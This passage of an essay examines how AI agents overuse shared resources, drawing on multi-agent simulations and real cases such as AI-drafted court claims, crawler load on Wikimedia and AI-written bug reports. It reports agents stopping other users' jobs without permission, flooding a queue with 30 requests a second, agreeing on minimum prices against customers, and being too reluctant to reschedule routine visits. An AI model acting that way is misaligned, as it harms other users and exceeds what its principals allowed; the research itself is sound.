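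Calling every commons problem a case of Goodhart's law can also suggest the wrong remedy. If the problem is a bad measure, the obvious remedy is a better measure. That may be enough for Adam, but Ben needs a different incentive and Clara needs an agreement with the others.

The law also tends to suggest that somebody is cheating. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), for instance, people go to some expense to change the data a model uses to make predictions about them. But the herders don't distort anything, and the field can be ruined even when all the records are accurate.

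No single agent has to optimise very hard, either. Manheim considers methods that restrain an agent, such as having it choose at random among good options instead of always taking the best. He concludes that they don't protect against systemic failures caused by agents' interactions. If the twenty agents in his first model each added 0.05 instead of 0.1, they would bring the measure exactly to the threshold, but forty such agents would bring it back to 2.

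The comparison does add a warning about evidence. The theory of externalities explains what follows if an act harms other people by a certain amount, but someone still has to find out what that amount is. People often estimate it when few others are acting, and the estimate may be accurate at the time. But it may not hold when many more act. For example, even a careful trial of fifty agents on a quiet website can't show how fifty thousand would affect it.

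### Where recent reports on AI risk place the problem

Hammond and colleagues sort failures among AI agents by the agents' goals. *Miscoordination* is a failure among agents with the same goal, *conflict* is a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals partly differ, and *collusion* is unwanted cooperation, as when sellers keep prices up. Conflict covers any outcome in such mixed settings that could be improved for someone without making anyone else worse off, so it includes the depletion of a shared resource, even if nobody is hostile. One of their examples is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later.

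Under this scheme, the hundred drivers are in conflict, while Manheim's twenty agents are miscoordinating if they share a goal. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They warn that conflict may get worse, because more capable agents can also pursue selfish aims more effectively. They consider Manheim's approach helpful for some, but not all, of the risks they discuss.

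They also stress that making each agent faithful to its user is not enough, because a perfectly loyal assistant would still reserve all the tables if its user wanted that.

Reid and colleagues give the commons problem its own name, *shared resource management failure*, and class it as a failure of strategy and incentives, alongside dishonest bargaining and price collusion. It occurs when agents that each sensibly pursue their own users' aims degrade a resource they share, as groups of AI agents have done in simulated fisheries.

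One of their examples is an organisation that gives a team of agents a fixed daily allowance for using a paid online service. Each agent uses the service whenever it helps with its own task, and together they exhaust the allowance long before it resets. All of them then have to stop, including those that used very little. If the agents care only about their own tasks, this is conflict in Hammond's sense. If they all want the organisation to succeed but don't know how much the others are using, it is closer to miscoordination, and showing them the remaining balance might be enough to prevent it.

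Reid and colleagues also distinguish systems by who is in charge. When one organisation runs all the agents, it can count them and test them together. When several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, each can monitor its own agents but not the overall pattern, which leaves what they call a *population-scale monitoring gap*. On the open internet, nobody may have the authority to collect the figures. Each operator is then like a fishing fleet in Manheim's second model, which knows its own catch accurately but not the total.

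## Do AI agents overuse what they share?

In 2024, Piatti and colleagues published GovSim, a simulation in which AI agents repeatedly take from a shared lake, pasture or river. In the version that *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes, the resource holds up to 100 units, whatever the agents leave doubles before the next round, and the resource collapses if it falls below 5. Only a small fraction of the models kept the resource from collapsing. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), most failures happened because the models couldn't reason about the long-term effects of taking more.

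Five agents can each take 10 units a round for as long as the game lasts, but if they each take 11, they empty the lake in the fourth round.

Talking and making rules sometimes helps. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a GovSim fishery in which five agents could write their own laws and vote on them. They could penalise anyone who caught too much, move resources between members or expel a member. When fish were plentiful, this raised the survival rate of the whole group by 22.5 percentage points. When the lake couldn't feed all five, the advantage disappeared. The agents proposed laws that would have saved the group, including laws to expel members, and then voted them down.

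A group of five agents can't show what hundreds would do, and a website or a power grid may have far more users than that.

### Groups of four and groups of sixty-four

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested larger groups with fewer model calls. Each model described a strategy once, in ordinary words, and then turned the description into a short program that played the game without asking the model for a decision in every round. Half the instructions asked for a strategy that put the group first, using words such as "altruistic", and half for one that put the player first, using words such as "opportunistic". Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 programs of each kind for each of three games, or 9,216 in all.

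Each game lasted 20 rounds. The players could not talk, and they saw only how many had cooperated in the previous round. In the *public goods game*, a player either keeps 1 unit or puts it in a pot, which the game doubles and splits equally among everyone. In the *collective risk game*, everyone receives 2 units if at least half the players give up their 1 unit, and nothing extra if fewer do. In the *common pool game*, players take either a little or a lot from a stock that regrows. If they all take a lot in the first round, the stock is permanently gone.

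The researchers first mixed each model's group-minded and selfish programs in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. Groups generally did worse as the selfish share rose, but the models differed a lot. In the public goods game, groups made up only of GPT's selfish programs earned almost the least possible, while Gemini's selfish programs contributed often enough to do fairly well. In the common pool game, Gemini looked like the safest model in groups of four, which did well with any mixture. But its groups of 64 reached only half the possible welfare, even when every program was supposed to put the group first.

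Group-minded programs could also be wasteful. In the collective risk game, only half the players need to contribute, but groups made up entirely of these programs contributed more than necessary.

The second experiment simulated 512 users, each with an assistant built on one of the three models and told to be either group-minded or selfish. The assistants played in random groups. Then each user compared results with another user and sometimes copied that user's model and instruction. The chance of copying ranged from 27%, if the other user had done worse by the largest possible margin, to 73%, if the other had done better by the same margin. The table shows the population after 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs. Welfare is 0% at the worst possible total and 100% at the best.

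| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

In the public goods game, everyone earns 2 units a round if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. Users in groups of four therefore earned about 1.65 units a round, and users in groups of 64 earned about 1.04.

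Group size matters here for the same reason it did with the split restaurant bill. Each unit contributed becomes 2 units, which are split equally among the *n* players. In a group of four, the contributor gets back 0.5, a net loss of 0.5. In a group of 64, she gets back about 0.03, a net loss of about 0.97. The group gains 1 unit in both cases, but in the larger group almost all of the benefit goes to other people.

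This can't be the whole explanation, because a purely selfish player would keep her unit even in a group of four. Willis and colleagues suggest that some small groups happen to contain only group-minded players, who do so well that others copy them. If half of all players are group-minded, this happens in one in 16 groups of four, but in only one in about 18 quintillion groups of 64.

Strategies that respond to other players probably matter too. Claude's and GPT's typical group-minded programs contributed if at least one of three other players had contributed in the previous round, while Gemini's came closer to requiring all three. In a group of four, a selfish player can end this cooperation and then lose out along with everyone else. Among 64 players, one more selfish player hardly changes what the others do, so she keeps her unit and still collects from the pot.

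The results don't predict what real users will do. The simulated users cared only about payoffs and switched assistants at no cost, and the outcome depended on how strongly they responded to differences in payoff. The models were also small and did little reasoning, and each had to commit to its strategy in advance. But larger groups carried more risk at every setting the researchers tried.

### A reserve that the agents themselves needed

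In these games, a player who takes more usually gains while the others lose. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues studied a case in which agents also harmed their own prospects. Four copies of the same model each ran a household that had 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of spare electricity by day and needed 10 kWh at night, so each household was 2.75 kWh short and the four together were 11 kWh short. They could make up the difference from a shared reserve, which held up to 60 kWh and started half full, the level at which it regrew fastest.

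Each agent was told to keep its own household running throughout the experiment. It was also told that heavy use would lower the reserve's future capacity "for everyone, including you", but not that there would be 24 rounds. The agents could not communicate with each other. In the main experiment, the researchers changed only how fast the reserve regrew. The table shows how far the reserve was below the level at which it regrows fastest, averaged over ten runs for each model.

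| Most the reserve can regrow in a round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10 kWh | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39% | 46% | 58% |

All three models maintained the reserve as long as it could regrow by the 11 kWh they needed, but depleted it when it regrew more slowly. At the slowest regrowth rate, they practically emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. They then had to buy expensive grid electricity, more than 93% of it in the second half of the run.

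They could have avoided this with fairly small cuts in use. At the slowest rate, the four households together needed about 1.8 kWh a night more than the reserve could replace, or a little under half a kWh each. Each household had 3 kWh of flexible use that it could switch off.

The researchers' calculations suggest that the main cause was something other than a tragedy of the commons, despite the resemblance. They worked out what four purely self-interested agents would do if each valued the service it received in any round 95% as much as service in the round before. Those agents would preserve the reserve at every rate in the table. Dividing the loss among four households was therefore not enough to ruin the reserve, because a patient agent had enough selfish reason to hold back.

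The models' results looked more like those of self-interested agents with a discount factor between 0.90 and 0.92. The small difference from 0.95 compounds over time. Service ten rounds from now counts 60% as much as service today with a factor of 0.95, but only 35% with 0.90.

Impatience therefore explains this failure better than divided costs do, but it can still matter that each agent bears only part of the damage. With a discount factor of 0.90 and the slower rates of regrowth, four agents choosing separately drain the reserve, while a planner who chooses one rule for all four preserves it.

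The comparison shows what happened to the reserve, but not how the models reasoned. Poor planning or a misunderstanding of regrowth could produce the same decline as self-interest. When the researchers asked for more reasoning at the slowest regrowth rate, Gemini's average shortfall dropped from 46% to 10%, but GPT's and Grok's did not improve. The calculation for self-interested agents is also approximate, because the researchers included only agents that follow a fixed rule and accepted a result once their search found no agent that could gain much by switching rules.

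The researchers tested only groups of four agents. A useful further test would put one agent in charge of all four households. If it still drained the reserve, dividing the costs among agents could not be the cause.

### One agent each, or one agent for everyone

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, made that kind of comparison in four other settings. It used up to five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol. In each setting, either every user had a separate agent or one agent served them all. The separate agents did worse as a group in all four settings, even when they could message one another. But only some of their failures resemble overuse of a commons.

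In the closest case, agents shared a budget of tokens, the pieces of text that AI models read and write. Between 4 and 16 researchers each gave an agent a list of jobs to run overnight on that budget. In one example, the jobs needed 288 million tokens, but the budget was 100 million. If all the jobs had run at the same pace, each would have been about a third finished when the tokens ran out, and a job that produced value only at the halfway point and the end would have produced none. Averaged over the scenarios, separate Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for a single Opus 5 agent.

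Part of this loss arises because the agents share a supply of tokens, so any that one agent uses are gone for everyone. Larger teams scored worse, and their lower scores were closely associated with tokens used on work that nobody finished. But many agents never started their users' jobs and used no tokens, so they can hardly have taken more than their share. In teams of four, 82% of the GPT-5.6-sol agents did something during the night, compared with only 25% in teams of sixteen.

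GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times a night, while Opus 5 never did. Nights with this kind of interference usually produced more total value, presumably because some jobs mattered less than others, but the users whose jobs were stopped or shrunk may still have been worse off.

In another setting, four programmers each wanted a fix added to shared software before a deadline, but there was not enough time to test them all. An agent that takes a slot in the queue for a minor fix can keep out a vital one and so harm another agent's user. Separate Opus 5 agents achieved 81% of the value of the best plan, and a single agent achieved 92%.

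This loss had more to do with ignorance than with selfishness. When the researchers told the separate Opus 5 agents which corrections mattered most, the agents delivered about 97%, more than the single agent. Like Adam, the herder who would sell his cow if he saw the milk records, they did not need a fine to behave better.

The clinic had no free appointments, so fitting in an urgent patient meant moving somebody's routine visit, and the agents were too reluctant to do this. Opus 5's agents often booked the urgent patient for a later day instead, and Sonnet 5's offered alternatives such as a place on the waiting list. Separate Opus 5 agents succeeded in 70.5% of cases, against 84.3% for a single agent. With firmer instructions to book urgent patients the same day and act on what they heard, the separate agents reached 95.3%. The agents had coordinated poorly and misjudged priorities, and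 part of the solution was to make them more willing to use the shared calendar.

In the last setting, agents placed a group food order or made a shared booking, and one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as separate agents did. Separate agents usually failed because one of them acted before seeing the request. In at least 94% of the runs that ended in an order or booking, the agent that placed it was the requester's own or had been sent the request, but it had seen the request before acting in only 47–67% of them. Preventing agents from placing an order until they had read their messages fixed 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 45.5% when the researchers reran them without this change.

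None of these comparisons isolates the effect of divided costs. A single agent takes everyone's costs into account, but it also knows what everyone wants and never has to wait for a reply. In the software queue, the separate agents overtook the single agent once they knew the priorities, which suggests that much of its advantage comes from what it knows.

### When copies act alike

People who share a road or a server have different habits, which helps spread out their demand, but copies of one model differ less. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. The agents soon set up background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests.

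Each agent had an obvious reason to do this. Suppose ten agents compete for places and the system picks requests at random. If each agent asks once a second, each gets a tenth of the places. An agent that asks 30 times a second while the others ask once gets 30 of every 39 places. If all ten ask 30 times a second, each is back to a tenth, but the system now receives 300 requests a second instead of 10.

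Anthropic presents the run as a failure of conformity, but agents built on different models would have the same incentive. The post doesn't give the number of agents in the run or compare them with a mixed group. Some of its other examples are better evidence of conformity, because the agents had nothing to gain by matching one another. When 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time, 18 of them named their version of the code "mvp-game-loop". Several agents asked to write fiction on any subject chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another experiment, agents could build anything impressive, and more than half built either a compiler that can compile itself or a ray tracer, a program that draws images by simulating light.

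Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than this, since they will have different histories and won't all run on the same model. It still expects them to vary less than people would in the same situation.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, measured how much such conformity can lengthen trips. Each day, 50 copies of GPT-5.4-mini chose between two identical roads. A trip took 20 minutes plus up to 80 more, in proportion to the share of drivers on the road, so an even split gave everyone 60 minutes. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. When the message also warned that many drivers would probably follow this tip, the average rose to 95 minutes, because nearly all the agents expected a crowd on the recommended road and took the other one.

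With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, a trip on the busy road took 95 minutes. Any agent that switched alone would have needed only 26, but hardly any switched, even after 100 rounds. This was not a tragedy of the commons, because an agent would have gained by acting alone. Clara, the herder who knows that selling her cow won't save the field, would lose money by selling it.

People did much better in the same game. Twelve groups of 20 people averaged about 62 minutes per trip, with or without the tip and warning. Some people consistently took the road that had been quieter and others consistently avoided it, which may have kept traffic balanced between the roads. When 5 people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people learned to use the road the agents were avoiding. The people's trips averaged 44 minutes, while the agents' averaged 80.

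The size of the effect depends on the model. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When GPT-5.4-mini was allowed to reason before choosing, its average time with the warning fell to between 70 and 75 minutes. But agents running GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, crowded onto one road at the normal reasoning setting even without the warning. Every prompt included an instruction to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged the agents to second-guess one another.

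*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, found a similar pattern with two servers. In the last round of the experiment, nine agents each had one remaining chance to finish a job. One server could take six jobs and the other two. When the agents saw evidence that the larger server was working again after a failure, four of the five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, sent all or nearly all their jobs to it. When all nine jobs went to the larger server, only six succeeded, and the smaller server stood idle.

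A small difference between the agents could fix this. The researchers gave each agent a number without saying what it was for. When the nine agents had different numbers, Sol's groups completed an average of 7.25 out of 8 possible jobs. They completed 5.12 when all nine had the same number and 6 when they had no numbers. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also did best with different numbers, but Claude Haiku 5.5 ignored them and kept sending every job to the larger server.

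### A thousand callers

Conformity can overload a resource even if no agent uses it more. Suppose a thousand agents each call a server a tenth of the time. If they decide independently, about 100 are calling at any moment, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 9.5. A server that can handle 130 calls at once would then be overloaded only about one moment in a thousand.

If the thousand agents act in step, they all call a tenth of the time and none call otherwise. The average is still 100 calls, but when the agents do call, the server gets a thousand calls at once and has to turn away 870. If damage rises with the square of the number of calls, as in the earlier example of a hundred users, acting in step does about ten times as much damage on average as acting independently.

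Even a weak correlation between the agents' decisions matters. Let *r* be the correlation between any two agents' decisions to call, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always act together. The standard deviation is the square root of 90 × (1 + 999*r*). With *r* at 0.01, it rises from 9.5 to about 31, and if the number of calls roughly follows a bell curve, the number exceeds 130 about one moment in six. A correlation that small would be very hard to notice by watching two agents. Testing one agent alone would not reveal it, because each agent calls a tenth of the time whatever the value of *r*.

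### One policy for every copy

Copies of an AI agent are dangerous because they act alike, but this could also make them easier to restrain. If one company's assistants decided whether each of the hundred people in Poole and Mackworth's town drove or walked, the company would be choosing between everyone driving and everyone walking. If it cared about the people who breathe the fumes, it would therefore consider the combined effect of all the trips. Similarly, in the energy reserve calculations, a single rule for all four households preserved a reserve that they drained when each chose separately.

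A single policy can also assign different actions to different copies. In the experiment with two servers, the researchers gave each agent a random number between 0 and 1 and told those with a number below 0.22 to use the smaller server and the rest to use the larger one. On average, this sends about two of nine agents to the smaller server, which is the number it can handle. Sol and Haiku followed the rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs out of 8. Haiku had ignored its number when nobody explained it, so the instruction changed its behavior.

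Copies might also reach such a policy by themselves. An agent that knows the others have the same model and instructions could expect them to decide as it does, and so compare everyone driving with everyone walking. There is little evidence that copies reliably do this. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma run by Anthropic, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their rewards, even though they could talk to one another. They coordinated better in a pricing game, explicitly agreeing on minimum prices by the third round, but in a real market their customers would have paid more as a result.

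A company that trains a model also doesn't control everything the model's copies do. Users write their own instructions and can tell their assistants to take more of a shared resource. Rival companies may not limit how much their own models take.

If one company's assistants always walk while a rival's always drive, the rival's users do better, as the drivers did when the residents of only one street walked. In Willis and colleagues' simulation, users tended to copy whoever was doing better, so in groups of 64, selfish assistants ended up in the majority in all three games.

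## Where do small burdens from AI systems already add up?

In a simulation, researchers know how many agents there are and how much each one takes, and they can rerun the simulation without the agents. The people who run a court or a website can't do this. They see a queue growing and have to work out how much of the growth comes from AI, often with little evidence except the style of the letters they receive.

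### Letters to the government

In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) looked for public services that might be experiencing *agentic flooding*, which they define as a surge in the number or complexity of requests that is caused by AI agents and substantially strains the service. They count ordinary chatbots as agents because most can now use tools such as web search.

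The researchers used a language model to search for cases across 12 countries and 13 kinds of service, and found 2,288 candidates. To enter the dataset, a case had to meet three conditions. First, AI had to plausibly make the service easier to use, for example by drafting a complaint that people can submit online. Second, an official statement or another good source had to report a change in demand consistent with this explanation. Third, the service itself or a reputable outsider, such as an established newspaper, had to attribute the change to AI. Only 84 candidates, from 11 jurisdictions, met all three.

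In 50 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues studied, the service received more requests. In 76, the requests became longer or more complicated, and in 42 both happened. In 87% of the cases, people used AI to produce text with little effort. For example, someone asks a chatbot for a legal-sounding letter and then does the rest by hand. Schmitz and colleagues did not yet see agents navigating government websites on their own.

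A sender can produce a letter with AI in a few minutes. The time needed to read it varies widely, but some letters to German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, ran to more than 4,000 pages. At two minutes a page, a clerk would need more than three working weeks to read one. Some of these courts had 55% more cases in 2025 than the year before and largely blamed AI-generated claims.

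When chatbots make letters easier to write, people file more claims. Suppose a woman has a one in ten chance of winning €400 if she appeals against a decision, and writing the appeal would take an evening that she values at €60. The appeal is worth €40 to her on average, so she doesn't file it. If a chatbot cuts the effort to the equivalent of €5, her expected net benefit rises from −€20 to €35, but the court still needs as long as before to decide the case. Her neighbour has a nine in ten chance of winning the same amount, but he writes badly and would have had to pay €400 for help. He didn't appeal before either, but with the chatbot he does. The court now has one weak case and one strong one, and it has to read both to find out which is which.

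Schmitz and colleagues do not claim that AI caused any of the surges. Demand for a public service also depends on policy changes and the economy, and some of the increases they plot began before the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Only 25 of the 84 cases have yearly figures. Each service counts in its own units, so nobody could add the cases into one total even with complete figures.

The criteria for including a case also affect which services appear. An official can recognise a chatbot's prose in a long letter but not in a form with three short boxes, so services that accept long letters are probably overrepresented. Other surges in submissions may be missing because nobody has publicly blamed AI for them.

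Officials blamed AI in 58 cases, and only outsiders did in the other 26. Schmitz and colleagues argue that if AI was not the cause, many people in different countries and kinds of service must have made the same mistake independently. That is reasonable, but the mistakes might not be very independent, because officials everywhere have read the same news about chatbots and AI is a convenient excuse for a backlog. The evidence is better where researchers can read the submissions. Shah and Levy, whom Schmitz and colleagues cite, found a "dramatic increase" since 2022 in the share and length of US federal cases in which people represent themselves, though they too could only presume that AI was the reason.

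The strain so far is moderate. Schmitz and colleagues found overworked staff and requests for bigger budgets, but nothing worse than earlier campaigns of mass-produced comments had caused. The more serious cases were mostly court claims and objections to tax valuations, where a successful submission is worth money or obliges the authority to do a lot of work. The effort of filing had also been the main limit on the number of submissions, since few of these services restricted how much a person could send.

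Governments responded explicitly in 56% of the cases, usually in small ways. In 21 cases they introduced their own AI tools, such as software in Brazil for spotting fake medical certificates. In 14 cases they made submission harder. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, and Japan blocked some internet addresses from sending comments to a public consultation. In 13 cases they changed the service slightly. South Korea, for example, offered a way to check whether a case number was genuine. Based on how earlier surges ended, Schmitz and colleagues think such responses work, but they did not measure whether these ones did.

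More requests can also mean that a service is reaching the people it is for. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, years before chatbots, reports rose by 33%, and presumably most of the new ones were about real problems, such as potholes. AI can explain the rules, check whether someone qualifies, keep track of deadlines and spare people from repeating their story to several officials. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on how many people have claimed in the past, so the budgets assume that some people who are entitled to money will not ask for it. If AI helps them ask, the department will need more money and staff, which may be well worth paying for. Charging a fee to claim would reduce the staff's workload, but it would deter poor claimants most, including many with good claims.

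### Pages that few people read

A *crawler* is a program that downloads web pages automatically. AI companies use crawlers to collect text and pictures for training models, and AI agents download pages while working on a task. Whoever runs the crawler or agent spends almost nothing to download one more page.

A crawler's visit costs a website more than a human visit. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, explain why for the sites of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia. When people in one region keep asking for the same article, a nearby data centre stores a copy and sends it to each of them cheaply. If nobody has asked for an article in a while, the request has to travel to one of the main data centres. People tend to read the same popular pages, whereas a crawler goes through everything, including articles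 that hardly anyone opens.

As a result, bots made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive requests. If both figures describe the same traffic, a bot's page view was about three and a half times as likely as a person's to be one of those expensive requests. The Wikimedia Foundation reports about 25 billion page views a month, so bots would account for nearly 9 billion of them.

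Between January 2024 and April 2025, the bandwidth that Wikimedia used for multimedia files grew by 50%, mostly because programs were collecting images for AI models. This left less spare capacity for surges in human traffic. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. Traffic doubled, and a few of Wikimedia's connections were full for about an hour, so pages loaded slowly for some readers.

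Suppose, for illustration, that a connection can carry 100 units of traffic and normally carries 40. A popular video that adds another 40 does no harm. But if crawlers have already raised the normal load to 60, the same video fills the connection. Readers then notice the video's effect on the site, though the site would have coped with the video without the crawlers.

The evidence linking the burden to AI is stronger here than for most of the government services, because Wikimedia can examine the requests. But the 65% figure includes bots of every kind, and it measures their share of the most expensive requests rather than of Wikimedia's spending.

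Some crawler operators, like the herder Adam, may not know that they do any harm. According to the Wikimedia Foundation, some newcomers don't understand the costs they cause. In large companies, several teams may collect the same data because nobody has an overview. Other operators probably do know, because they get around limits on download speed or disguise who they are.

The programmer Simon Willison sees no excuse for crawling Wikipedia, because anyone can download its text in bulk. The Wikipedia editor HaeB pointed out that Wikimedia had offered no bulk download of its pictures and other media files for over a decade, so even a considerate company had to crawl for them. Mueller replied that bots also crawled the text, which was available in bulk. She thought companies preferred one tool that works on every website to a special one for Wikimedia. This saves each company a little programming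 but leaves thousands of websites to deal with the traffic.

Download limits can also hinder people the site wants to help. In April 2025, Wikimedia asked automated users to download media at no more than 25 megabits a second, or about 270 gigabytes a day. At that rate, copying the 144 million media files it then had would take almost six years if the average file were 4 megabytes (a guess). HaeB worried about this because volunteers who fall out with the foundation are supposed to be able to copy everything and start again elsewhere.

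Smaller sites have had similar trouble. Read the Docs, which hosts software documentation, reported in 2024 that one crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes in a month, costing the site over $5,000 in bandwidth. That is about seven cents a gigabyte, so a typical page would have cost a tiny fraction of a cent. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) reports on other sites, including SourceHut, where programmers store and share code. SourceHut's founder, Drew DeVault, wrote in 2025 that fending off crawlers took from 20% to 100% of his working time, depending on the week. For a small organisation, losing that much time may well be a bigger loss than the bandwidth charges.

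More recently, operators have also complained about agents. In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation said that agents run by OpenAI had made millions of automated requests to its sites and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to a service that lets anyone search Wikidata, its database of facts (Greig, *Wikimedia Foundation*, 2026). It said this might have contributed to a partial outage in May. According to Wikimedia's incident report, half of outside queries timed out and six servers gave answers based on data more than 20 hours old (cited in Novaknown, *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill*, 2026).

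Wikimedia has not shown that the service would have stayed up without these agents. If they did contribute, it was probably not because of the number of pages they read. Even ten million page requests would be only 0.04% of the page views that Wikimedia serves in a month. But one database query can keep a server busy for much longer than one page request. As with the jobs in the queue, a long query does disproportionate harm when the server is already crowded.

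Wikimedia also has to pay people to notice crawler traffic, find out who is responsible and block them. Under its 2026–27 plan, it aims to halve the time its engineers spend fighting crawlers and to move more commercial bots from its public service to a paid one (summarised in Datta, 2026, *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan*).

### Reports that somebody has to check

A server can answer thousands of requests a second. A volunteer who reads bug reports may manage one in an evening.

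Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free program that a huge number of devices use to transfer data. In July 2025 he described the work of its seven-member security team. A stranger could report a supposed flaw in hope of a reward, and three or four members would then each spend between half an hour and three hours checking it. The team received about two reports a week. About a fifth of that year's reports looked like AI-written nonsense, and only about one in twenty had turned out to describe a real vulnerability.

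By these figures, each report took between 1.5 and 12 hours of the team's time. Nonsense reports arrived about once every two and a half weeks, so they would have taken the seven members a combined half an hour to five hours a week. That is small next to Wikimedia's billions of page views, but a volunteer who gives curl three hours a week could easily lose most of that time to a flaw that doesn't exist. Stenberg did not count most of the useless reports as AI-written.

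He stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026, hoping that fewer people would send reports without checking them. He did not object to AI itself. In the autumn of 2025, a researcher had sent him a list of problems found with AI tools, which led to dozens of corrections. But good reports also take time, because somebody has to fix the problems they describe, so a project could be overwhelmed even if every report were correct.

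Scientific conferences have a similar problem with papers. At STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, a committee of 99 researchers chooses which papers to accept. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* warns that AI makes it much easier to write papers that make progress on important problems, or even solve them, without understanding the problem or the field. Such a paper used to take an expert months to write. It can now take far less time, but another expert still has to decide whether it is correct and important.

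The committee says the 2025 and 2026 conferences "had ~800 submissions", which must mean about 800 each. It expected 1,200 to 1,600 in 2027, which would be growth of 50% to 100%, in line with the 50% and 66% increases it reports for two similar conferences, SODA and ITCS. If 800 had been the total for both years, the committee would have been expecting submissions to at least triple.

The public list for 2027 has 1,665 papers, more than double the earlier number and slightly above the top of the forecast. If each paper needed three readers from the committee, each member would have about 24 papers to read with 800 on the list and about 50 with 1,665. Outside experts do some of the reading, but they are busy with the other conferences. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, received 12,000 submissions for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027.

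Nobody has published a count of how many of the 1,665 papers depended on AI. The committee adopted its new rules because of AI, which seems the most likely explanation for the sudden jump at several conferences. But AI also helps skilled researchers, and some of the additional papers are surely good. Machine learning was already growing fast before AI could write papers, so AI may explain less of the increase at ICLR.

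STOC received its 2027 submissions even though it had increased the work needed to submit a paper. Its *Call for Papers* limits each author to five papers and requires authors to post every paper publicly before submitting it. It also asks for a 20- to 30-minute video of an author explaining the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* adds that the speaker must be a human author and that a reviewer may reject a paper because of a poor talk, without considering the paper's technical merits. Papers whose authors missed the video deadline of 16 November count as withdrawn, so the committee may have fewer than 1,665 to review.

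The video offsets some of the advantage that AI gave authors. An author who doesn't understand the proof can't easily talk about it for half an hour, and a reviewer may notice the lack of understanding within a few minutes. The limit of five papers probably helps less. It stops one person from sending fifty papers, but 333 people working alone could send 1,665 without breaking it.

### A quarter of a watt-hour

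Electricity is the case where people most often set a small number against a large one and conclude that somebody must be wrong.

In August 2025, Google estimated that a median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, enough to run a 100-watt television for about nine seconds. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, that much electricity costs about two thousandths of a cent. Earlier that year, the International Energy Agency estimated that the world's data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of all electricity. It expected their use to more than double to about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI as the main reason.

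Both figures can be right, but the second is not just the first multiplied by the number of prompts. If a billion people each sent ten such prompts a day, the prompts would use about 0.9 terawatt-hours a year, roughly 0.2% of what data centres used in 2024. Prompts would account for all 415 terawatt-hours only if everyone on Earth sent nearly 600 a day.

The rest of the electricity goes to other work, such as storing photographs, streaming films and running banks' computers, which data centres did long before chatbots. Google's figure leaves out the energy used to train a model, and it is a median, so half of all prompts use more. Some probably use far more, such as those that make the model reason at length. An agent that calls a model a thousand times to finish one job would use 240 watt-hours even if each call used no more than the median prompt. That is less than a typical oven uses in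 half an hour, but a company might set off millions of such jobs without anyone deciding on each one.

One prompt uses less electricity than a television does in ten seconds, so a person deciding whether to ask a chatbot for a recipe can reasonably ignore the energy use. Someone who designs an agent needs to know how many calls it makes and how many people will use it, because one setting may change the energy use of a million jobs. A company that plans power lines needs the total for its region rather than the figure for one prompt. Data centres use 1.5% of the world's electricity, but they cluster together, so they can take a large part of one grid's supply.

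Electricity use is also less hidden than the other burdens. Data centre operators pay for their electricity, so they have a reason not to waste it, even if their users don't see the bill. Other people may still bear some of the harm and expense, such as pollution from power stations and, depending on the rules, part of the cost of new power lines.

### Is the pasture a good comparison?

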